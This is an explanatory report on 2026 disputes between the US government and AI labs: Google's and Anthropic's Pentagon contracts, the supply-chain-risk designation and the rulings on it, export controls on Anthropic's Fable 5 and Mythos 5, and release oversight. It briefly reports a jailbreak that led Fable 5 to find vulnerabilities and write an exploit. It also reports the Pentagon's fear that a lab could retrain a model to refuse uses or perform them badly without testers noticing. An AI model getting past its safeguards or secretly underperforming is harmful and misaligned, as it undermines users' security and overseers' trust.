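In 2018 Google had little to lose by giving in to its employees. Maven brought in $15 million, while the company depended on engineers its competitors were eager to hire. It had encouraged employees to speak out since its early days, and they could find each other on internal mailing lists. Once the emails leaked, the secrecy of the contract and the low value Greene had given for it made the executives look evasive. Officials criticised Google for leaving but did little to punish it.

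Most of this had changed by the second protest in 2026. Laura Nolan said that after Maven, Google closed many of its mailing lists and its internal social network. Layoffs made engineers easier to replace, or at least more afraid of being replaced. A third of those who signed the April letter asked to stay anonymous for fear of retaliation. An unnamed DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues didn't know about the deal or the letter.

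OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted similar terms, and Walker could tell staff that Google was acting "in line with the approaches of other major AI labs". Refusing had also become dangerous, since the Pentagon had just designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Turner had warned managers that the administration could also use Google's government contracts and antitrust cases to put pressure on the company.

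The difference in product may have mattered as much as any of these. Maven needed engineers to adapt software for the Air Force, so a team could delay the work by refusing to do it. In 2026 the Pentagon bought access to Gemini, a model that Google was already building for everyone else. An engineer who objected could no longer refuse only the military work and would have had to stop working on Gemini altogether.

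Turner concluded early that petitions, strikes and even a hundred resignations would not move Pichai. He thought a few researchers Google could not replace might, if they were ready to leave. A larger group would be easier to break up, because the company could offer some members large bonuses to stay. He placed his hopes in Dean alone, and had lunch with him in March to make the case. There is no public sign that Dean threatened to resign before Google signed, so the idea remains untested. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms anyway and that xAI would still have supplied its models, but he thinks Google could then have refused to sign.

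## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's contract terms, 2026

Anthropic turned down similar terms two months before Google signed its classified deal. The refusal came from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, rather than from protesting staff. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Anthropic sued in two courts. One set aside a designation in August 2026, and in September the other upheld a second designation made under a different law.

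### Two limits

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, in March 2025. A Pentagon agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting the company for 18 months. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

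Anthropic let the Pentagon use Claude for some purposes that it forbade to ordinary customers, such as offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. But its terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude could pick out a target and launch a strike on its own. Both limits were purely contractual, as Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

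In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI service for its staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two of them. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon AI contract. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, kept exchanging drafts by email.

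Trust fell further in a dispute over the American military raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later appeal ruling, media reports said Anthropic had raised concerns with the contractor Palantir about Claude's role in the raid. Michael wrote that the episode made him doubt whether Anthropic would let its software keep working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Before the Pentagon took any action, Amodei told it that the company had no objection to that use.

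### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

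| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 February | Amodei publicly refuses, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree |
| 27 February | Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announces the designation |
| 3–4 March | Hegseth signs two designations under separate laws, and Anthropic receives the letters |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and in Washington |
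| 26 March | Lin suspends the measures before her |
| 8 April | The appeals court in Washington declines to suspend the other designation |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic |
| 25 September | The appeals court rules for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

In his post, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase out its products. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. Hegseth added that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even on unrelated work. The two sides were still negotiating on the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received the designation, when Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the latest draft.

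Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. No court has decided whether the government can use its power under the Act to put defence orders first to make an AI company supply a model on terms the company has rejected, or train a new model without the usual refusals. Such an order would have raised much the same question as the FBI's demand that Apple write new software.

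Lin thought the threat undermined the designation, because it implied that Anthropic was essential to national security days before Hegseth called it a danger. The two positions conflict less than she suggested, since a customer can badly want a product and still distrust its maker. But an official who really feared sabotage by a company would be unlikely to consider forcing it to keep supplying the military.

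### The Pentagon's case

Hegseth's main argument was the one behind the criticism of Google in 2018, that elected leaders, not companies, make military policy. On this view, laws already govern weapons and surveillance, and a company that adds its own prohibitions is making policy without having been elected. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeal. He wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business," but he objected to a supplier of critical technology reserving control over lawful military uses (Thayer, 2026).

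The Pentagon also said it wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans nor weapons without human involvement, the two uses Anthropic prohibited, according to a Fox News report carried by the radio station WFMD. It objected to needing permission. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. A commander under attack cannot wait for a company to answer the phone. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, but if Michael's account is accurate, the phone call would have given it one.

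The second argument was about the technology. A company that sells a rifle can't change how it fires after delivery, but an AI company trains a new model every few months, and the Pentagon wants the new ones because they are better. Nobody can read a model's weights and list everything it will refuse to do. A supplier that believed a use was wrong could train the next version to refuse it or to do it badly, and testers might miss the change. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeal judges there was a "very real prospect of new red lines".

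The argument about elected government is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, but it does not show that a supplier who refuses its terms is dangerous. The designation therefore depended on the argument about retraining.

### Anthropic's case

Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without human supervision, and that a mistake could kill the wrong people. In an email of 15 January he told Michael that Anthropic based the limits on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations.

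His objection to surveillance was different because it concerned the law as well as the model. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and browsing from commercial data brokers, often without a warrant. Officials once lacked the time to combine such records on millions of people, but an AI model could do it cheaply. Each step might be lawful even if the result was the kind of surveillance that the warrant requirement exists to prevent, so a promise to obey the law would not have met Anthropic's concern. The ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology made a similar argument about gaps in existing law when they asked to support the company in court (*Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union*, 2026).

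Third, Anthropic argued that a disagreement over a contract is not sabotage. Saboteurs hide what they are doing, but Anthropic had stated its limits openly, and the Pentagon had worked under them for about two years. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the appeal judges that officials who did not trust the model could stop buying it.

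The Pentagon could reasonably reply that testing weapons is its job and that it should decide when one is ready. That reply is more convincing on autonomous weapons than on surveillance. The disagreement over autonomous weapons was largely technical and could change with the next model, whereas on surveillance the Pentagon was asking to be bound only by the laws Anthropic considered inadequate.

### Two laws with different words

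Hegseth acted under two statutes, and Congress had given different courts the power to review actions under each. Anthropic (2026) stressed in its appeal brief that the designations were separate and made under separate authority.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 concern about attacks on military systems through global suppliers | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
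| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Warning to the company | The statute requires none in advance | Required in advance, unless the need is urgent |
| Court | A federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
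| Outcome | Set aside on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September |

Both laws require the secretary to find in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Neither law mentions a supplier who refuses a contract term. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions for the predecessor of § 3252 described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

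### What Lin decided

Lin reviewed three actions: Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the § 3252 designation. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March, three days after Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations".

Anthropic's technical evidence, which the government did not dispute, contradicted this. Once the Pentagon has installed a Claude model, the model does not change, and Anthropic cannot reach it, alter it or shut it down. The company can only train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The government then argued instead that the replacements might contain hidden changes, but it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

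In Lin's view, this left only the claim that Anthropic, unlike other labs, could not be trusted. Michael's memo had partly blamed the loss of trust on the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Under the test she applied, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the punishment. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had kept quiet, and Lin found that it could not. For two years, officials had praised Claude and cleared the company for secret work with the same limits in place. Nobody mentioned a supply-chain risk until the argument became public, and the punishment came the day after Amodei's statement.

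Lin also ruled that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond, and that the company did not meet the definition in § 3252. Hegseth's ban on contractors had no basis in the statute. By then the government was defending a much narrower ban than he had announced. Its lawyers had told Lin that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, as the law firm Wiley reported in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. At a hearing in July, they conceded further limits on Hegseth's authority, according to Parloff's (2026) live coverage, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*.

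One part of Lin's reasoning seems doubtful. The government had written that it would worry about hidden changes whatever the contract allowed, and she took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the measures by signing. But Hegseth had offered Anthropic exactly that in his ultimatum. Her strongest evidence was how far the measures reached, since a refused contract term can explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why the Department of Veterans Affairs and the housing finance regulator had to stop as well.

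### The majority's reading of "manipulate"

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit had only the § 4713 exclusion to review. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, started from the statute's words "any person". Anyone who might manipulate how a product is designed or works, and so stop it from functioning, can pose a supply-chain risk. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to decline certain tasks, and Katsas noted that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. He considered this manipulation, even if Anthropic meant well, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

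Lin had looked at one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, and considered it minor. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

The two courts differed most over retraining. Katsas saw a risk even without a remote kill switch. He reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Lin thought the Pentagon could test each new version. Katsas left that choice to the secretary, who had preferred "a clean break" to the delay and expense of checking every contractor's use of Claude. His court had reasoned similarly in April, when it refused to suspend the exclusion. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of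 War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military procurement during a war.

On free speech, Katsas agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy and that exclusion had harmed the company, but he found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. His argument, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), rests on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon gave it a $200 million agreement anyway. Amodei published an essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. Hegseth acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term. Katsas granted that Hegseth's post was full of "pungent statements" but thought it was mainly about the refusal.

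Anthropic had also complained that it received no warning. The court held that any error was harmless, because the Pentagon sent its reasons on 19 March, considered the company's reply and rejected it on 3 June.

The timeline is good evidence against the claim that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for its opinions, at least for this narrower measure. The reading of "manipulate" is harder to accept. Every AI lab trains its models to refuse some requests and often replaces its models. On this reading, they all pose the risk the statute describes, and the secretary can choose which to exclude.

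### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson had called the Pentagon's action a "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May. In her dissent she argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it. Congress had listed it after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", which describe hostile and deceptive acts, so she reasoned that it should cover similar acts and not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". She did not need to consider free speech because she had decided that the statute did not authorise the exclusion.

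The majority's best reply is that Congress wrote "adversary" in 2010 and "any person" in 2018, which suggests that it wanted the newer law to reach further. But Congress could have meant to cover friendly companies that secretly tamper with their products, and not those that openly refuse a request. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements about the law describe different threats.

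The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in § 3252. Lin also considered a government-wide ban and a boycott by contractors, neither of which was before Katsas. But the two judges disagreed about the government's motive after reviewing largely the same weeks of events. Lin asked whether Anthropic's speech was a substantial part of the motive and required the government to prove that the speech was not decisive, while Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion.

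### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant the request. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, but they make a rehearing a realistic prospect. The exclusion stays in force until the court acts.

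Congress could settle the question faster than the courts. According to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a defence spending bill under discussion in July would bar the government from designating an American company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms. This would protect companies that refuse terms in future, however the judges interpret "manipulate".

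### What OpenAI agreed to

On 27 February, hours after Hegseth's post, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. It said it shared Anthropic's concerns about domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons and had told the Pentagon it opposed the designation. But it accepted "all lawful purposes", the wording Anthropic had refused.

OpenAI published part of the contract, which bars the Pentagon from using the models to direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Within days, after criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause stating that officials would not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including by using personal data bought from brokers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company had rushed the original announcement.

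Critics noted that the limits depend heavily on rules the government writes. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not ban autonomous weapons, and a later secretary could rewrite it. The word "intentionally" also leaves room for data on Americans that agencies collect while watching foreigners, as they did under the surveillance orders Yahoo fought. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei called OpenAI's protections "safety theater". He later apologised for the memo's tone.

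OpenAI's defenders put more weight on the technical safeguards. The company runs the models in its own cloud, so the Pentagon cannot install them on a drone. It keeps control of its safety filters and has staff with security clearances who can see how the system performs. OpenAI also says the contract ties its limits to the relevant laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so later changes cannot loosen them.

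These are real advantages over a written promise that Anthropic could not check. OpenAI may well notice a misuse that Anthropic would have missed. But if the Pentagon and OpenAI disagree about whether a use is lawful, the published terms do not clearly let OpenAI decide. And under the D.C. Circuit's reading, the filters OpenAI controls are a way to "manipulate" the product, so a future secretary could use them as a reason to act against the company.

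### What the refusal cost

Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and its revenue from military contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 per cent. More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company in alarm. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

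Most of the predicted loss did not happen. By Anthropic's figures, its annualised revenue rose from $14 billion in February to more than $30 billion in early April. Lin gave such growth little weight, because she had suspended the widest measures in March. But the § 4713 exclusion was in force the whole time, so the growth suggests that Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer. The $200 million agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in February. A smaller lab, or one that depended on defence work, would have been much worse off.

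The September ruling may still drive contractors away from Anthropic. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggested that firms with Pentagon business consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. The exclusion does not require that, but a contractor may find it simpler than proving that Claude had no part in its military work. The trade association CCIA also complains of the uncertainty for contractors in its response, *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

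Other parts of the government kept dealing with Anthropic. In April the company briefed officials on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and Amodei and senior White House staff discussed working together. News reports said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos. Lin asked why officials would want these dealings with a company they considered an intolerable risk, and the government offered no evidence to explain it. But in June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic under export rules to withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks.

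The company also gained public support. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store the day after Trump's order. In the D.C. Circuit, fifteen outside briefs backed Anthropic and one backed the government. The signers of the briefs for Anthropic included former service secretaries, retired officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Several of the groups were defending their own interests, because technology firms that sell to the government could face the same treatment.

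Both limits still stand, and nothing public suggests that Anthropic has offered to drop either. It kept the freedom to refuse uses it judges unsafe, which Google gave up in April, and control over how it trains its models. But the limits now apply to fewer of the people they were meant to restrict, because OpenAI, xAI and Google all supply the Pentagon's classified networks on broader terms. The refusal has probably affected which companies' models the military uses more than what the military may do with them.

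## Government control over the release of AI models and findings, 2026

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about how one customer could use Claude. From June 2026, the government also influenced when Anthropic and its competitors could release new models to anybody, although no federal law requires a licence for this. Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal site Lawfare. He argues that no single step created this system and that it resulted from several steps together, mainly an executive order, an export order against Anthropic and a request to OpenAI. The Center for American Progress, the left-leaning think tank where Conner works, published his fuller argument as *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

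### Thirty days' early access

The hacking skills of Mythos, which Anthropic had announced in April, prompted the first of these steps. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told officials to design a framework that would work like this:

1. Officials test models' hacking skills with a classified benchmark, and the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
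2. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building is covered.
3. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as power companies and banks can repair their systems before attackers get a similar tool.

The framework is voluntary, and the order says that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that the administration could not lawfully have imposed permits anyway without relying on a statute. But the disclaimer applies only to that section, and a later clause preserves every power that agencies already have by law, including the Commerce Department's power over exports.

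### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use it. A person close to Anthropic, quoted in the Miami Herald, said the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release.

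Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the secretary of commerce. It required a licence before any foreigner could have access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The letter did not explain the danger in any detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company later learned that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Fable 5 had responded to the jailbreak by identifying several software vulnerabilities and writing code showing how to exploit one of them.

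Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere. Anthropic was defending its own product, but it named the models, so others with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison.

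Officials described the decision differently. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that it rested on "our evaluation of the risks", S&P Global (2026) reported. He would not confirm that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. When pressed on who had done the evaluation, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true if officials thought the underlying model was so dangerous that even a small gap in its safeguards was unacceptable.

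### Is a chatbot's answer an export?

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence. Officials had often sent such letters to firms selling chips and chip-making equipment to China. Lutnick's letter cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a separate regulation on goods that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

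Both were a poor fit, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The military intelligence rule names particular countries, but the letter covered all foreigners. Commerce had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software remotely is not an export if they do not receive the technology or source code behind it. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests some legislators thought Commerce did not yet have that power.

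Fable 5 users get answers to their questions but never see the model weights. Commerce's best argument that this access is still an export is probably distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers to an enormous number of questions. Enough access could then transfer some of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument unconvincing for foreigners inside the United States. The export rules let companies share a program's object code, the form a computer runs, with foreigners there, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

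Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June in a letter titled *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked, among other things, whether he had followed the public notice and interagency process that the 2018 Act requires for identifying emerging technologies. Kessler replied in July that no interagency review had taken place and that an is-informed letter did not need one.

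Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the judge may have nothing left to decide. The government had avoided binding rulings in the *Progressive* and *Bernstein* cases in much the same way.

### What Anthropic promised

On 26 June Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the conditions from a letter that Reuters had seen. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic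 failed to keep its commitments.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stops the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The company offered officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and computing power for government research.

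Anthropic also promised to show the government, before publication, its reports on how criminals and foreign states misuse its models. The promise as published gives officials no right to change or delay these warnings. Cryptographers accepted a similar arrangement with the NSA in 1981, but Anthropic made its promise just after one of its products had been taken off the market.

Anthropic kept the freedom to build protections into its models, and the government wanted those protections to be stronger. In February, the Pentagon had demanded that Anthropic remove restrictions. The demands are compatible because a government can want a model to be safe when the public uses it and unrestricted when the government does. Together, they left Anthropic with less say over both uses.

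### OpenAI's twenty customers

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 while the controls on Anthropic were still in force. Two White House offices asked it to stagger the launch, according to Quartz (2026), and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access customer by customer. On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it was starting with a preview for a small group of partners. About 20 companies took part (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026).

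Altman called the limited launch "bad news". OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default" (quoted in RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing*, 2026), but said cooperating was the best way to reach wider availability.

On 8 July Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, which followed the next day. A White House official objected to the word "cleared", saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies."

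That correctly describes the executive order, but Kessler was more candid about the pressure a week or so later. When a congressman asked him how the government could make the next lab come forward voluntarily, he answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway. This is the best evidence for Conner's thesis, because the official who controls exports himself described the export power as the alternative to volunteering.

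### Seven unpublished pages

Officials finished the voluntary framework around the start of August but did not publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) announced a lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy to obtain it under the Freedom of Information Act. The group also wanted to know the legal authority behind the framework, the names of the trusted partners, and the terms on which AI companies join a new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

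The government replied on 30 October that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. Its index, described in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), shows that the framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Officials withheld the framework under three exemptions, which cover classified information, information that another law protects, and privileged internal documents.

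Some of this secrecy is easy to defend, since a published hacking benchmark would help attackers and developers could train their models to score well on it. But companies need to know whether the rules cover their models, and they can be told this without seeing the test questions. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the benchmark classified while publishing a simple threshold of computing power or capability. Conner also asks whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could prevent safety testing like that done by Britain's AI Security Institute, which tested Fable 5's safeguards for Anthropic before launch.

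### Protection or favouritism?

A company with billions of dollars at stake in a launch is a poor judge of its own product, and officials may know from intelligence what hostile states could do with it. Early access also does little harm if it is short. GPT-5.6 reached the public less than two weeks after its preview began. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues that the June order laid the basis for a workable system, and that its main fault was leaving participation voluntary. Conner himself concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

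Conner objects to one president having this power without published rules. Officials could, he says, name one political party's organisation as a trusted partner and leave out the other's, or hold back a company's model while approving a competitor's. He does not claim that either has happened. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the system as an involuntary preapproval regime, as Conner does.

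The administration's fight with Anthropic over military contracts makes it reasonable to suspect retaliation, but the evidence is mixed. OpenAI had good relations with the Pentagon and still had to limit its launch, and the conditions for restoring Anthropic's models concerned security, not the military uses the company had refused. But OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order, backed by criminal penalties, three days after its launch. Published criteria would let outsiders see whether this difference in treatment was due to the models or to the companies.

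### The White House Accord

On 29 September companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. "Super Intelligence" here means AI in general. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), an executive order of the same day told agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of AI, without changing the legal definition.

On 3 December, the White House set deadlines for the Accord's voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) lists six companies that agreed to the commitments: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They are to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

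Voluntary commitments carry no legal penalty of their own, so a company that misses a deadline would mainly risk embarrassment and the administration's displeasure. After the events of June, that displeasure could hurt the company, but nobody knows whether officials would use export controls to punish a company for failing to hire an auditor. The auditors' value will also depend on what they are allowed to see and whether they can publish it.

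### Anthropic's draft bill

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic had accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided that a statute set out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. The company was also drafting such a statute, and on 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that it had been circulating in Congress. By contrast, the scientists who backed the McMahon bill in 1945 campaigned for it in public.

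Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would let the government block a model only if it convinced a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would not require outside evaluators to have a licence, and it would override some state laws on AI. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that safety advocates said the draft was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic replied that it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it said was "not precise enough".

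The draft would protect labs from arbitrary officials better than it would protect the public from a careless lab. A court hearing would have corrected the worst feature of the June order, which was that it took effect at once on evidence Anthropic had received only verbally. Commerce would probably have lost under the draft's standard if other models could do everything the jailbreak revealed. But the standard would make it hard to stop a dangerous model, since officials may have good reason to fear a catastrophe well before they can prove it is imminent. The draft's evaluators would also be unlicensed, so nobody would have checked their competence or independence in advance.

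### Findings about encryption

The government can order a company to switch off a model running on the company's own computers. A mathematical discovery is harder to control, because the First Amendment clearly protects research papers and nobody can recall one after publication. Anthropic faced this problem in the autumn, when an internal Claude model produced new results on lattice cryptography.

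A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Lattice-based ciphers rely on the difficulty of finding particular points in the grid, such as the one closest to a given position. Governments and companies are adopting them because a large quantum computer could break RSA and most other public-key systems now in use. Many practical versions use lattices with extra algebraic structure, which makes the keys shorter but may give an attacker something to exploit.

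Anthropic published four papers on 30 November, with proofs checked by computer. Three support the security of some kinds of lattice system, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). The fourth describes an attack, a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. Such an algorithm slows down faster than any fixed power of the problem's size *n*, but far more slowly than an exponential one. A simple example shows the gap when *n* is 1,024:

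| Type of growth | Example | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | *n*³ | 2³⁰, about a billion |
| Quasi-polynomial | 2 to the power (log₂ *n*)² | 2¹⁰⁰ |
| Exponential | 2ⁿ | 2¹⁰²⁴ |

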